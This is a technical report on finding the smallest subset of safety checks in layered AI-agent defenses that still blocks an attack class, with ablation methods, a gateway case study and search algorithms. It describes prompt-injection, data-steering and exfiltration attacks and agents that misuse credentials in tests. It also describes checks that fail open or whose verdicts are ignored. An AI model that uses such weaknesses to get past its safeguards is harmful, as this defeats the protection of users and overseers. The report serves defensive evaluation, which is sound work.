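# Minimal Sufficient Cores in Safety Mechanisms: Finding the Smallest Subset of Checks That Still Blocks an Attack Class

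## What is a minimal sufficient core of a defense?

A minimal sufficient core is a set of safety checks that blocks a given class of attacks with every other check off, but lets some of those attacks through if any one of its own checks is removed. The idea applies to any system with several overlapping checks. This report covers AI agents, which are programs in which a language model reads text, calls software tools and acts on a user's behalf. Developers rarely rely on one check to keep an agent safe. They combine filters on incoming text, classifiers, permission rules and confirmation steps. Each of these counts as a check if it is a separable part of the defense that can block, alter or escalate an input or an action.

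Many of these checks exist to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker plants an instruction in text the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or tool output. The University of Illinois' *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (2026) explains that the attack works because the model receives the user's request and the untrusted text in the same context and cannot reliably separate instructions from data.

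Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, describe a typical layered defense. Fixed rules catch the obvious attacks, a second layer catches attacks reworded to evade those rules, a slower neural classifier decides the borderline cases, and a default blocks whatever remains unresolved. Some defenses have many more layers. *NRT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on AI operators in safety-critical control rooms, has ten optional guardrail layers, each of which allows, modifies or blocks what it checks. Experimenters can switch most of these layers on or off separately, but a few depend on one another.

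To ask whether some of these layers would be enough alone, one must first define the attack class, which is the stated set of attacks that the defense should block. This set is always larger than the sample that anyone tests. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) define the class as attacks that feed the agent false data, without planting any instruction, so that it follows a harmful branch of a plan it was already allowed to carry out. Their sample is 199 attack cases built on 101 tasks. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, so it depends on how success is defined. Zingrillo and colleagues count a success as soon as the targeted harmful action breaks the constraints in force at that moment. A rule that required the attacker to finish a longer scheme could give a lower rate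 on the same runs.

The definition of a sufficient core also needs a threshold for how often attacks may succeed. In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) call a set of safeguards protective if harm occurs in at most 5% of runs. The choice matters for defenses close to the threshold. The four-part defense in *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) let 4.2% of injections through, so it is sufficient at a 5% threshold but not at 4%. The gateway that Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş studied missed 2,416 of 12,500 malicious prompts (about 19%) with everything switched on, so at a 5% threshold the full defense is insufficient and there is little point in looking for a core inside it.

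### Why look for a small core?

Every stage of a layered defense adds latency, memory use or another model call, but the amount varies a good deal. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, signing a message took 3 milliseconds and cleaning text at each handover between agents took 12. For a workflow of six agents and fifteen messages, this added 225 milliseconds to the original 4.8 seconds, or 4.7%. Few operators would give up a working check to save that much time, but they might give one up to avoid calling a large model on every input.

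False alarms can make an agent fail harmless tasks as well as slow it down. *VeriGrey* (2026) includes a test of a classifier that inspects every tool output for injected instructions. With no attack present, adding the classifier reduced the agent's success rate on its users' tasks from 85.0% to 50.4%. In a simulated operations service, So and colleagues found a similar effect from four written safety rules. An agent allowed only three steps per task completed 30% of harmless tasks with the rules and all of them without. With four steps allowed, the same rules caused no measurable drop in the calibration runs, so the effect of a check on task success depends on how many steps the agent can take.

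Dropping a check to reduce such drawbacks can let more attacks through. When Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş removed their gateway's memory of past attack patterns, false alarms on 12,500 harmless prompts fell from 520 to 314, but the gateway missed 258 more attacks. A search for a core tries to avoid this by removing only checks that the defense can lose while still meeting the security threshold.

The last reason is ease of audit, a concern that predates AI agents. *Efficient Generation of Inductive Validity Cores for Safety Properties* (Ghassabani, Gacek and Whalen, 2016) deals with model checkers, programs that prove mathematically that a design never enters a forbidden state. Certification standards for safety-critical systems usually call for a table that traces each requirement to the parts of the design that meet it. If the table lists parts the proof didn't need, it gives readers false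 confidence in how complete the requirements are. Someone auditing an agent similarly benefits from knowing which five of its forty rules are enough to block an attack.

### Exact definitions

Let S be the full set of checks and T any subset of S. Let h(T) be the attack success rate when only the checks in T are on, and let τ be the threshold.

- T is *sufficient* if h(T) ≤ τ.
- T is a *minimal sufficient core* if T is sufficient and no proper subset of T is sufficient.
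- A *minimum core* is a minimal sufficient core with the fewest checks, or with the lowest total cost, of all such cores.
- A check is *necessary* if no subset of the remaining checks is sufficient without it.

A minimal core stops blocking the attack class if any check is removed, but it isn't necessarily a minimum core, because a different core may have fewer checks. A necessary check belongs to every core. A defense can have several cores with no check in common, in which case no check is necessary. The definitions also assume that turning a check "off" has one clear meaning, which is often not true in a real pipeline.

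The phrase "minimal sufficient core" is descriptive, not a settled term. Researchers on agent defenses use various words for the same thing. For example, So and colleagues speak of "protected" subsets and reserve "sufficient" for a single safeguard that protects alone. Neighbouring fields have more settled terms. Ghassabani and colleagues define an inductive validity core as any subset of a design's constraints from which the safety property still follows, and call it minimal if it contains no smaller core. In their example, a design keeps both *a* and *b* true but the property requires only *a* or *b*, so either constraint alone is a minimal core.

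In reliability theory, which studies how a system's success or failure depends on its components, a minimal sufficient core is called a minimal path set. *Structure functions and minimal path sets* (Marichal, 2014) gives the standard definition: a set of components that keeps the system working and contains no smaller set that does. Its counterpart is the cut set, which for a defense is a set of checks whose joint removal lets the attack class through. The size of the smallest cut set is the defense's margin, the fewest checks that must fail before the defense stops being sufficient.

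### Five checks and three attacks

Suppose a defense has five checks, A to E, and the attack class has three attacks. A blocks all three. B, C and D each block one, and E blocks none.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | blocks | blocks | | | |
| Attack 2 | blocks | | blocks | | |
| Attack 3 | blocks | | | blocks | |

Suppose also that the attacker tries each attack equally often and that τ is 5%, so a sufficient subset must stop all three. Of the 32 possible subsets, 18 do: the 16 that contain A, and the two that lack A but contain B, C and D. Most of these include checks they don't need. Only {A} and {B, C, D} contain no smaller sufficient subset, so they are the two cores.

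{A} is the minimum core by count, but {B, C, D} could be the minimum by running time. For example, A might be a call to a large model that takes a second, while B, C and D are text rules that take a millisecond each. The two cores share no checks, so no single check in this defense is necessary.

The cores can also be derived from the attacks. *Trust a Few* (2026), a paper on the weakest assumptions under which a protocol remains secure, lists the assumptions that would stop each minimal attack, then looks for the minimal sets that contain at least one item from every list. In the five-check example, the lists are {A, B}, {A, C} and {A, D}. A appears in all of them, so {A} is one such set. The other is {B, C, D}, because a set without A needs all three of the other checks. The paper proves that there is only one such set exactly when each minimal attack has only one remedy. A defense built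 like this one therefore has a unique core only if no two checks block the same minimal attack.

Those three lists are also the smallest cut sets. Removing A and B lets attack 1 through, removing A and C lets attack 2 through, and removing A and D lets attack 3 through. Removing any single check lets no attack through, so the full defense has a margin of 2.

Marichal's algebra packs all of this into one line. Let each letter equal 1 if its check is on and 0 if it is off, and let φ equal 1 if the subset is sufficient. Then

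φ = a + bcd − abcd.

The terms with coefficient +1 are the two cores, and *e* does not appear because E never changes the outcome.

### Why removing one check at a time misses redundancy

To find out what each check contributes, leave-one-out ablation switches off one check at a time, leaves the others on, and records how far the attack success rate rises. Experiments of this kind are the norm. Of 19 layered prompt-injection defenses that Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş examined, 16 came with measurements that removed or isolated components.

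In leave-one-out ablation of the five-check defense, the attack success rate is zero whichever check is removed. Without A, checks B, C and D together block every attack, and without any other check, A still blocks them all. A zero therefore doesn't show that a check does nothing. Only E does nothing, and removing all five checks because each scored zero would let in every attack. The margin distinguishes the checks even though the success rate is the same for all of them.

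| Removed from the full set | Attacks that get through | Margin of what remains |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | none | 2 |
| E | none | 2 |
| A | none | 1 |
| B, C or D (one of them) | none | 1 |
| A and B | attack 1 | already insufficient |

Engineers have known about this effect for decades. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) gives the example of two amplifiers wired in parallel. The system keeps working if one amplifier fails "open", because the other still works, but it fails if either one fails "short". Testing the system only by opening one amplifier at a time would therefore make both look dispensable.

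The same pattern appears in measurements of agent defenses, though the evidence comes largely from 2026 preprints and other groups have replicated little of it. So and colleagues gave an agent notes that held login credentials, some of which belonged to other users, and four written rules against misusing them. AUTH names the owner of each note, VERIFY has the agent match a credential to the person asking, PROFILE has it check the account after login, and CAUTION permits only the requester's own credentials. They measured misuse under all 16 subsets of the rules. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, AUTH and VERIFY were each sufficient alone, while the other two rules only reduced the harm. The full set had a margin of 2, so deleting any one rule left misuse below the 5% line. So and colleagues call such a deletion masked, because another safeguard still blocks the harm. They add that PROFILE looks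 weaker than it is because their audit counted as misuse the account check that the rule requires. When that check is not counted, PROFILE is also sufficient alone, which raises the margin to 3.

*Silent Egress* (2026) tests an attack that tricks an agent into sending secrets to an outside address. In thirty runs per condition, a list of permitted domains stopped every attempt on its own, and so did a check on redirects and suspicious addresses. Two prompt-based defenses used together let more than half of the attacks succeed. An agent that ran both network checks would have two cores of one check each against those attacks, and leave-one-out ablation would score both checks at zero.

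The remedy is to remove checks together. In *Names Are Not Objects* (2026), which tests a defense for AI coding agents, a guard on version-control commands and a sandbox for running programs partly overlap. Removing either one alone exposes something, and removing both lets five attacks through. The paper treats removing both as the way to see what either of two overlapping defenses prevents. A fuller search for cores extends this from pairs to larger sets, but the number of subsets doubles with each added check, so ten independent checks have 1,024.

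Leave-one-out results answer a narrower question, which is how much a defense loses when one check is removed and the rest stay in place. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026) tests four gates that protect the shared memory of a group of agents. Removing the gate between private and shared memory lowered the main defense score from 73.6% to 60.0%, and removing any other gate lowered it less. The paper describes these figures as contributions "conditional on the remaining gates". A large drop shows that the remaining gates do not make up for the missing one, but a small drop could mean either that the gate does little or that other gates do the same work.

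### When more checks mean more safety, and when they do not

So far we have assumed that adding a check never lets more attacks through. A defense with this property is called monotone, meaning that h(U) ≤ h(T) whenever T is a subset of U.

Under monotonicity, adding checks to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient. Any set that contains a core is therefore sufficient, so a list of the cores describes the whole defense. Leave-one-out ablation doesn't detect redundancy, but it finds exactly the necessary checks, since a check is necessary just when the full set fails without it. Removing the members of a sufficient set one at a time is also enough to confirm that the set is minimal. Ghassabani and colleagues give the argument for their own cores. If a sufficient set T fails whenever it loses any single member, but some smaller set M inside T is sufficient, then T has a member x that M lacks.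 T without x still contains M, so it is sufficient by monotonicity, which contradicts the assumption that T fails without x.

In their setting, monotonicity is a theorem, because adding a constraint to a design can only rule out more behaviour. An agent's defense is not guaranteed to be monotonic, because some checks can release inputs. In the gateway of Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, early stages hold borderline inputs for a neural classifier, which blocks those it judges malicious and, under certain rules, can release those it judges benign. The classifier released twelve held inputs, and all twelve were attacks. If the classifier is unavailable, the gateway's fallback treats held inputs as malicious, so the system blocks twelve more attacks with the classifier off than with it on.

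The same mechanism can affect more than twelve prompts out of 12,500. When Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş placed a stronger public classifier, Prompt Guard 2, in an earlier stage of the gateway, the gateway caught 81.31% of attacks. Using the same classifier in the reviewing stage as well lowered this to 75.94%, because the gateway then acted on many more of that stage's benign verdicts.

Once monotonicity fails, removing members one at a time no longer proves that a set is minimal. In one such defense, a filter P holds every suspicious input, and two reviewers, Q and R, can release what it holds. An input is released only if at least one reviewer is on and every reviewer that is on calls it benign. Q wrongly clears one attack and R wrongly clears another. With all three on, each reviewer catches the other's mistake, so no attack gets through. Removing R lets through the attack that Q clears,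 removing Q lets through the attack that R clears, and removing P means nothing is held. {P, Q, R} therefore looks like a core, because removing any one member makes it fail, but it isn't minimal, because P alone blocks every attack.

The definition above excludes {P, Q, R} because it allows no proper subset to be sufficient, but the single-removal test does not exclude it. The margin, which So and colleagues define as the fewest deletions that lead to any insufficient subset, keeps its meaning either way because it does not require monotonicity.

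### A core is relative to an attack class, a threshold and a model

Which checks belong to a core depends on the attack class. In the five-check example, removing attack 3 shrinks the second core from {B, C, D} to {B, C}. If we instead keep all three attacks and add a fourth that only E blocks, then E, which was in neither core before, becomes necessary, and the cores become {A, E} and {B, C, D, E}.

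The threshold has a similar effect. If the defense may let up to 40% of attacks succeed, one success in three is acceptable, so any two of B, C and D are enough and there are four cores instead of two. Real measurements fall on both sides of plausible thresholds. *AgentVisor* (2026) tests a defense that checks an agent's proposed actions in three ways. Without the part that checks whether an action suits the user's task, 38.95% of direct injections succeeded, which is above any sensible threshold. Without the part that looks for tampered parameters, 8.89% of indirect injections succeeded. If only those indirect attacks mattered, an operator could drop that part with a threshold of 10% but not with one of 5%.

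Dependence on the model is the easiest of these to overlook, because the text of the defense stays the same when the model changes. AUTH and VERIFY were each sufficient with DeepSeek, but when So and colleagues ran the same four rules with the weaker Qwen3-30B, no single rule was sufficient. Two other models, Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 5.5, followed none of the rules reliably. All four rules are written instructions, which protect only as far as the model obeys them. The network checks in *Silent Egress* act when a tool runs and do not rely on the model's obedience, so a core made of such checks is more likely to stay sufficient when the model changes.

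## What does it mean to switch a check off?

Whether a set of checks is sufficient also depends on what the experimenter means by "off". If every check reads every input and any of them can block it, switching one off lets through exactly the inputs that it alone would have blocked. In many agent defenses, though, earlier stages pass only part of the traffic to a later check. If the experimenter removes that later check, the program must still handle the inputs it would have judged. The program can let them through (failing open), block them by default (failing closed), or use a fallback, such as a simple rule the developers wrote for times when the check is unavailable. Each choice can give a different attack success rate for the same subset of checks.

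Deployed systems face this choice whenever a check crashes or times out. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a classifier that screens the prompts of coding agents for confidential data. The system blocks a prompt if the classifier takes longer than ten seconds, gives an unreadable answer or cannot be reached, because a leak cannot be undone, while a false alarm is only a nuisance. Failing closed has drawbacks in other settings. In *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which covers robots controlled by language models, a robot cannot continue its mission while the gate that authorizes its actions is down, so the paper proposes a short list of pre-authorized emergency actions, such as stopping or releasing a dangerous force. It also warns against letting the controller execute the model's raw command when the gate has crashed.

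Failing open is common. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, examined 496 places where 40 open-source agent systems call a language model. They found 146 cases, spread over 30 systems, in which the code answered a bad reply or a failed call with a default, or passed the failure on as a normal result. One case is an optional security check in Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, that asks a model whether a proposed tool call complies with a policy. The code can return an answer in six ways, and five allow the call, including those for an empty reply, an unreadable reply and a failed request. Two later guards would block the call if the check reported an error, but the code turns every error into an ordinary "allow", so neither guard ever acts. An experimenter who tried to remove this check by disconnecting its model would instead be testing a check that allows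 every call, and the two later guards would look useless.

### Four operations that researchers call ablation

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion, Substitution, Repair and Transplant*, separate four operations that often share the name "ablation".

- *Deletion* switches the check off. It removes the check's verdicts together with everything that exists only because of the check, such as the rule that selects inputs for it and the rule for cases it leaves open.
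- *Constant substitution* keeps the check and its surroundings in place but overwrites every verdict with "malicious", or every verdict with "benign". The change in results measures only what the verdicts are worth.
- *Repair* corrects a fault in the check and leaves the rest alone, to find out whether the system improves when the check does.
- *Transplant* puts a different check, already known to be good, in the same position. It answers the same question as repair but doesn't require a broken check.

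In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) similarly refine ablation inside neural networks by replacing a component's value with the constant that minimizes the model's expected loss.

### One classifier taken out in three ways

The four operations come from experiments on BARBICAN, the gateway with the neural classifier described in the previous section. It sits between an agent and the agent's tools. Its documentation lists four tiers: fixed rules, a semantic layer that compares each prompt with stored texts, a layer that sets the thresholds for holding or blocking a prompt, and the classifier. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş ran the live gateway on 25,000 prompts, half of them attacks. They first confirmed that the unmodified gateway reproduced its recorded decision on every prompt, so they could attribute later differences to their own changes.

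Only 7,453 of the 25,000 prompts reached the classifier. Without its verdicts, the number of changed decisions depended on what the gateway did with these held prompts.

| What happens to the 7,453 held prompts | Decisions that change |
|---|---|
| The gateway allows them, subject to its later steps | 674 |
| The gateway keeps them under review with the verdict "benign", so its default applies | 140 |
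| The gateway treats them all as malicious, as its fallback does | 12 |

When the gateway allowed the held prompts, a later step that re-examines allowed prompts blocked 6,767 of them again, and 686 got through. The gateway had already let 12 of those through with the classifier on, which leaves 674 changed decisions. All but one of these involved attacks, so a conventional ablation table would attribute 673 detections to the classifier.

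Keeping the prompts under review changed far fewer decisions, because the default blocks an unresolved prompt unless the remaining evidence against it is weak.

The figure of 674 also depends on what counts as a block. BARBICAN has an outcome called "allow limited", but the code executes the request as usual, with no restriction. All 674 changed decisions ended in that state. If an operator made "allow limited" block requests, deleting the classifier would change nothing on this benchmark.

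### Why no classifier could beat "always malicious"

The last two rows of the table are constant substitutions, so they isolate the effect of the classifier's verdicts. When Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş fixed every verdict to "malicious", 12 decisions changed, all of them attacks that the gateway now caught. Fixing every verdict to "benign" changed 140 decisions, all of them attacks that it now missed. No prompt appeared in both groups, so the classifier's verdicts could affect 152 of the 25,000 decisions, or 0.61%.

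Those 152 prompts form the admissible set, the held prompts that the gateway would release if the classifier called them benign. They also set a limit on what any classifier could achieve in that position:

1. For each held prompt, the classifier can return only "malicious" or "benign". The two constant runs therefore cover everything the gateway could do with that prompt.
2. For 7,301 of the 7,453 held prompts, the gateway blocks the prompt in both runs. No verdict makes a difference there, whether right or wrong.
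3. For the other 152, the gateway blocks on "malicious" and releases on "benign".
4. All 152 are attacks, so "malicious" is the correct verdict every time.
5. A perfect classifier would call all 152 malicious, and so does a line of code that never reads the prompt. A classifier that calls any of them benign does worse, and none can do better.

The mix of held prompts partly explains this result. The earlier stages had already separated most attacks from harmless prompts, so attacks made up 96.82% of held prompts, compared with 30.11% of the prompts that never reached the classifier. Only 237 held prompts were harmless, so even if the gateway had acted on every benign verdict, a perfect classifier would have made only 237 more correct decisions than one that always answered "malicious".

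It gained nothing because the gateway lets a benign verdict clear a prompt only if the prompt also meets several other conditions. One of these conditions alone rejected 7,441 of the 7,453 prompts when every verdict was "benign". A separate rule released some prompts with weak evidence, but none of the harmless ones.

This argument assumes that a verdict on one prompt doesn't affect how the gateway treats the next. The assumption held in the two constant runs, but it can fail because BARBICAN lowers its thresholds for users whose requests it often refuses. Forcing a different step, the one that re-examines allowed prompts, to block everything triggered this rule before the first measured prompt, and the number of prompts reaching the classifier doubled to 14,944. A substitution in a running system can therefore change the traffic as well as the verdicts.

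### Repair and transplant

The classifier had been broken throughout the recorded evaluation because a setting meant for another family of models inserted markers for unknown words between the real words in its input. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş measured its accuracy by AUC, the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The broken classifier scored 0.392 and the repaired one 0.855.

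After the repair, the gateway missed 48 attacks it had previously blocked and caught seven it had previously missed, so its detection rate fell from 80.67% to 80.34%. With every verdict set to "malicious", the rate was 80.77%. The repaired classifier returned "benign" for 2,747 held prompts, up from 1,342. Most of these verdicts had no effect, but 53 released prompts, all of which were attacks.

The transplant addresses the possible objection that even the repaired classifier was mediocre, by putting Prompt Guard 2 in the classifier's position. On the held prompts, Prompt Guard 2 had an AUC of 0.916, against 0.368 for the original classifier. The replacement changed 16 decisions, blocking 12 attacks that had got through and releasing four that had been blocked. Prompt Guard 2 also correctly classified 202 harmless prompts as benign, but the gateway released none of them. Replacing the classifier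 with a constant "malicious" verdict blocks the same 12 attacks without releasing the other four.

Prompt Guard 2 changed 1,015 decisions when it was moved to the semantic layer, because that layer's scores help decide which prompts the gateway holds. On a separate set of 900 attacks from public collections, detection rose from 31.2% to 45.4%. Without the gateway, the same classifier caught 78.2% of those attacks, with about as many false alarms. The arrangement of the stages therefore limited the defense more than the quality of its last classifier did.

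### When deletion gives the right answer

Deletion worked well for measuring the step that re-examines allowed prompts. This step blocked 1,221 of the 15,605 prompts it received, including 1,146 attacks, and switching it off lost exactly those 1,146 detections. Blocking 1,221 of the same prompts at random would have caught about 278 attacks, and blocking all 15,605 would have stopped every harmless prompt too. Most of the detections that deletion credited to the step therefore depended on how it selected prompts to block. The step had to pick out attacks from mostly harmless prompts, whereas the classifier received almost nothing but attacks.

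Deletion also has a clear meaning when no stage routes traffic to another. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş tested LLM Guard and NeMo Guardrails, two open-source defenses in which every component reads every input and one flag is enough to block. Deleting a component releases exactly the inputs that it alone flags, but this doesn't explain why it flagged them. LLM Guard's code scanner was the only component to flag 142 of the attacks and 143 of the harmless inputs. In one group of test documents, it flagged every text containing code, whether or not the text contained an attack. A core chosen using those attacks might keep the scanner because it recognizes the kind of document they appeared in.

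### What published ablations leave unstated

Published ablations of layered defenses tend to omit the share of attacks among the inputs that reached the removed stage. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş did not find this figure for any of the layered defenses they reviewed. Without it, a reader cannot separate the stage's own effect from the sorting that earlier stages had already done.

It also helps to know where the removed stage's inputs went, and *ADR* (2026) states this. The paper describes a detection system that Uber deployed on employees' laptops. A cheap first stage clears sessions that look harmless and sends the rest to a slower reasoning agent. The ablation removes the first stage and sends every session to the reasoning agent. The share of attacks detected rose from 66.7% to 80.5%, false alarms rose from zero to two, and cost per task rose by 29%. Because the paper states where the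 sessions went, a reader can tell that the gain came from the reasoning agent examining more of them. The benchmark had only 42 malicious tasks, so the rise amounts to five or six attacks.

An attack success rate also does not measure how many requests are left for human review. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, audited their earlier gateway, CASCADE, on 5,000 samples. Its final stage, a language model, reviewed 32.6% of requests and took 2.5 seconds each time. It turned 1,492 referrals to a human into blocks, which changes the outcome only if a referral does not already count as a detection. Even if only blocks count, the model's judgment added little. When Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş compared it with always answering "malicious", the two differed on 136 decisions, of which the model got 66 right and the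 constant answer 70. The model did shorten the queue for human reviewers.

### Testing whether anyone would notice a broken check

Programmers use mutation testing to judge the quality of a program's tests. They insert small deliberate faults, called mutants, and see whether any test fails. If every test still passes with a fault in place, the tests would miss that fault in real use too. Constant substitution can serve the same purpose for a safety check. It deliberately breaks the check by fixing its output at "malicious" or "benign". If the benchmark results barely change, the benchmark can't distinguish a working check from a broken one. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş note that one such run is enough to expose a check that contributes nothing.

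BARBICAN's corrupted classifier was in effect an accidental mutant, and it survived a full evaluation unnoticed. Rerunning the gateway on a different machine produced another. Small numerical differences reversed 166 of the classifier's verdicts but changed only two of the 25,000 decisions. Those two changed in opposite directions, so the totals stayed the same.

Such a test has to compare individual decisions, because gains and losses can cancel out in a total. It also needs a reliable baseline. In one series of the BARBICAN experiments, no further run could start until the unmodified gateway had reproduced its earlier decision on every prompt. A simpler test would have caught the original fault directly, by checking on a few fixed texts that the classifier receives its input in the same form as in training. After the repair, the form matched on all 20 texts tested.

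*Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) applies mutation testing in the strict sense to a program that verifies bundles of evidence, altering the verifier itself at the points where it rejects evidence. This measures whether the verifier's tests would detect that it had stopped rejecting evidence. Most earlier work on checkers, the paper notes, plants defects in the material a checker reads, which measures how many of those defects the checker finds.

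### How far the BARBICAN results reach

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş built the gateway they criticize. This gave them the access they needed, but they also chose which interventions to run and report. Other researchers can recompute the main results from the released records but cannot rerun the gateway, because Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş are withholding its source code until a graduate thesis is finished. The two say that nobody has yet applied the argument to a routed system built by an independent group.

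The prompts also limit the results. The project's own generator wrote 20,519 of the 25,000. Five hand-written rules account for 937 detections, more than any of the four documented tiers, but four of the five never fire on the public attacks because they match formatting that only the generator produces. All prompts were also fixed in advance, so no attacker could study the gateway and adapt. On this benchmark, the admissible set contained only attacks, but different traffic could put harmless prompts into it.

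One test of part of this concern used records drawn directly from public collections. Of 2,003 real harmless inputs and attacks, 323 reached the classifier, and fewer than half of those were attacks. Prompt Guard 2, used in place of the classifier, correctly labeled 114 of the harmless inputs benign, but the gateway still blocked all of them. The restrictions on benign verdicts were enough to make the classifier ineffective, even when it had many harmless inputs to separate from attacks.

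### What this means for finding a core

The attack success rate h(T) is undefined until we specify what "off" means for each check outside T. In BARBICAN, for example, the full gateway misses 19.3% of attacks, which meets a generous threshold of 22%. If removing the classifier means allowing the held prompts, the gateway misses 24.7%, so the classifier looks essential. If the held prompts stay under review, so that the default applies, the gateway misses 20.4%, and if it treats them all as malicious, it misses 19.2%. Both rates meet the threshold, so in these cases the classifier can be removed.

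The classifier looks essential in the first case because deleting it also removes the default block on unresolved prompts. The remedy is to count the rule that holds a prompt, the classifier that evaluates it and the default that blocks it as separate checks. A search could then drop the classifier and keep the other two, which would cut the gateway's mean time per request from 89.8 to 34.5 milliseconds. The list of checks has to come from the running code because documentation can be incomplete. In BARBICAN, the step that re-examines allowed prompts produced more detections than any other part, yet it is missing from the design documents.

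A check can also look useless because its verdicts never reach the output. Weng and colleagues found an extreme case in Skyvern, an agent that operates a web browser. Its policy engine denied a forbidden click in every run, but the code that performs clicks never read the decision, and the attack succeeded in four runs out of five. Deleting the engine would change nothing, but the sensible response is to connect it to that code.

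In other defenses, earlier layers remove every input before it reaches the check. *MutMem* (2026) tests a layered defense for an agent's memory in which signed labels removed all the poisoned entries before the last layer could act, so the paper gives no estimate of how well that layer works. An experimenter can distinguish these cases by recording how many inputs reach each check and how many decisions change under each constant verdict. If no inputs arrive, the experiment does not measure the check's quality. If many arrive but neither constant verdict changes a decision, a more accurate check could not have changed the outcome for those inputs.

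## How is the smallest sufficient subset found?

Once an experimenter has listed the checks from the running code and defined what "off" means for each, finding a core is a search problem. The basic step is a subset test, in which the experimenter switches on the checks in a subset T, switches off the rest, runs the sample of attacks, and sees whether the attack success rate stays at or below the threshold. With a sample of 200 attacks, each test takes 200 runs, so the compute a search needs depends mostly on the number of tests.

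Most search methods assume that the defense is monotone and that repeating a test gives the same answer. Under those assumptions, the search is one case of a general problem in logic, which is to find a minimal set with a yes-or-no property that stays true when the set grows. Marques-Silva and Janota (2014) show in *Computing Minimal Sets on Propositional Formulae I* that many problems about logical formulas take this form. "T is sufficient" is such a property, so methods that programmers and logicians developed for other purposes also work on safety checks, as long as they need only the yes-or-no answers.

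### Testing every subset

The most thorough method is to test all 2^n subsets of n checks, or 32 subsets for the five-check defense. This identifies every core, every cut set and the margin, even if the defense is not monotone. So et al. tested all 16 subsets of their four written rules. An agent with forty rules has about 1.1 trillion subsets, far too many to test.

If the defense is monotone, one test can settle many subsets. In the five-check defense, A blocks all three attacks, B, C and D block one each, and E blocks none. A test showing that {A} is sufficient also settles the other 15 subsets that contain A. A test showing that {B, C, E} is insufficient also settles its seven smaller subsets. Together, the two tests settle 24 of the 32 subsets.

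Someone who wants only a minimum core can test subsets in order of size, smallest first, and stop at the first one that blocks the attack class. If the minimum core of a forty-check defense has three checks, this takes at most 10,701 tests. That is feasible when the checks run in milliseconds, but not when each test runs a sample of attacks and every run calls a large model many times.

### Removing one check at a time

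One-pass deletion needs only n tests. It starts with the full set and tries to remove each check once. If the remaining checks are still sufficient, the check stays off for the rest of the search. If not, it goes back on for good. In alphabetical order, the five-check defense gives this sequence:

| Check tried | Subset tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | {B, C, D, E} | sufficient, so A stays off |
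| B | {C, D, E} | attack 1 gets through, so B goes back on |
| C | {B, D, E} | attack 2 gets through, so C goes back on |
| D | {B, C, E} | attack 3 gets through, so D goes back on |
| E | {B, C, D} | sufficient, so E stays off |

One removal order ends the search at {B, C, D}. In the order E, D, C, B, A, the first four removals succeed because A alone blocks every attack. Removing A then fails, so the search ends at {A}. Both results are minimal cores, but the first order misses the smaller one.

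The search discards A only if it tries A before B, C and D. In a random order this happens one time in four, so a few passes in random orders would probably find both cores. In a larger defense, some cores may turn up so rarely that random passes miss them.

The search needs only one pass and never has to retry a check it kept, because of monotonicity: switching off more checks cannot make the defense block more attacks. When the search tried to remove B, checks C, D and E together were insufficient. Removing any of those three later cannot make the rest sufficient, so B is still needed at the end.

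An experimenter can also use the order to favor certain checks. Trying to remove the slowest checks first produces a core that leaves them out where possible. This doesn't guarantee the shortest total running time, because leaving out one slow check may mean keeping many others.

### Removing checks in groups

If a defense has many checks and a small core, most single removals succeed, and it is quicker to remove several checks at once. Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, describe a method of this kind, delta debugging, which reduces a test case that crashes a program to a minimal one that still crashes it. For a defense, the property to preserve is sufficiency instead of a crash, and the search runs as follows:

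1. Split the current set into two parts and test each part alone. If one is sufficient, discard the other and start again within it.
2. If neither is sufficient, test what remains when each part is removed. If the remainder is sufficient, discard that part and continue.
3. If nothing works, split the set into twice as many parts and repeat. Stop when every part is a single check and no removal succeeds.

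Zeller's preprint on the same method, *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, includes an example that closely resembles a search for cores. A short C program crashed the GCC compiler, but the crash disappeared when Zeller switched on all 31 optimization options. In 7 tests, delta debugging found one option that prevented the crash on its own. Zeller removed that option and searched again, and another 7 tests found a second. The remaining 29 options together did not prevent the crash, so there were exactly two cores, each a single option. One-pass deletion would have needed 31 tests to find the first.

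Discarding a core and searching again can miss other cores that overlap with it. If the cores were {A, B} and {B, C}, discarding the first would also discard B, and C alone would not be sufficient.

Delta debugging needs many tests when the core is large. Zeller proves that it needs at most 2 log₂ n tests if one element is enough and every set containing that element passes, but up to n² + 3n in the worst case. For ten checks, the worst case is 130 tests, compared with 10 for one-pass deletion. In an example where three of eight elements were needed, delta debugging took 19 tests and one-pass deletion would have taken 8. The last few removals can also be very slow. In a test on random input to the program FLEX, delta debugging came within one character of its final result after 494 tests, then took more than 10,000 more to remove that character.

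QuickXplain also works on groups, but considers which elements the user prefers to keep. Junker (2004) designed it to explain why a set of constraints has no solution, using the constraints that matter most to the user. For a defense, it lists the checks in order of preference and splits the list in two. With the first half on, it finds which checks in the second half are still needed. It then keeps those checks on and finds which checks in the first half are needed. It splits and searches each half in the same way, and one successful test can remove a whole group.

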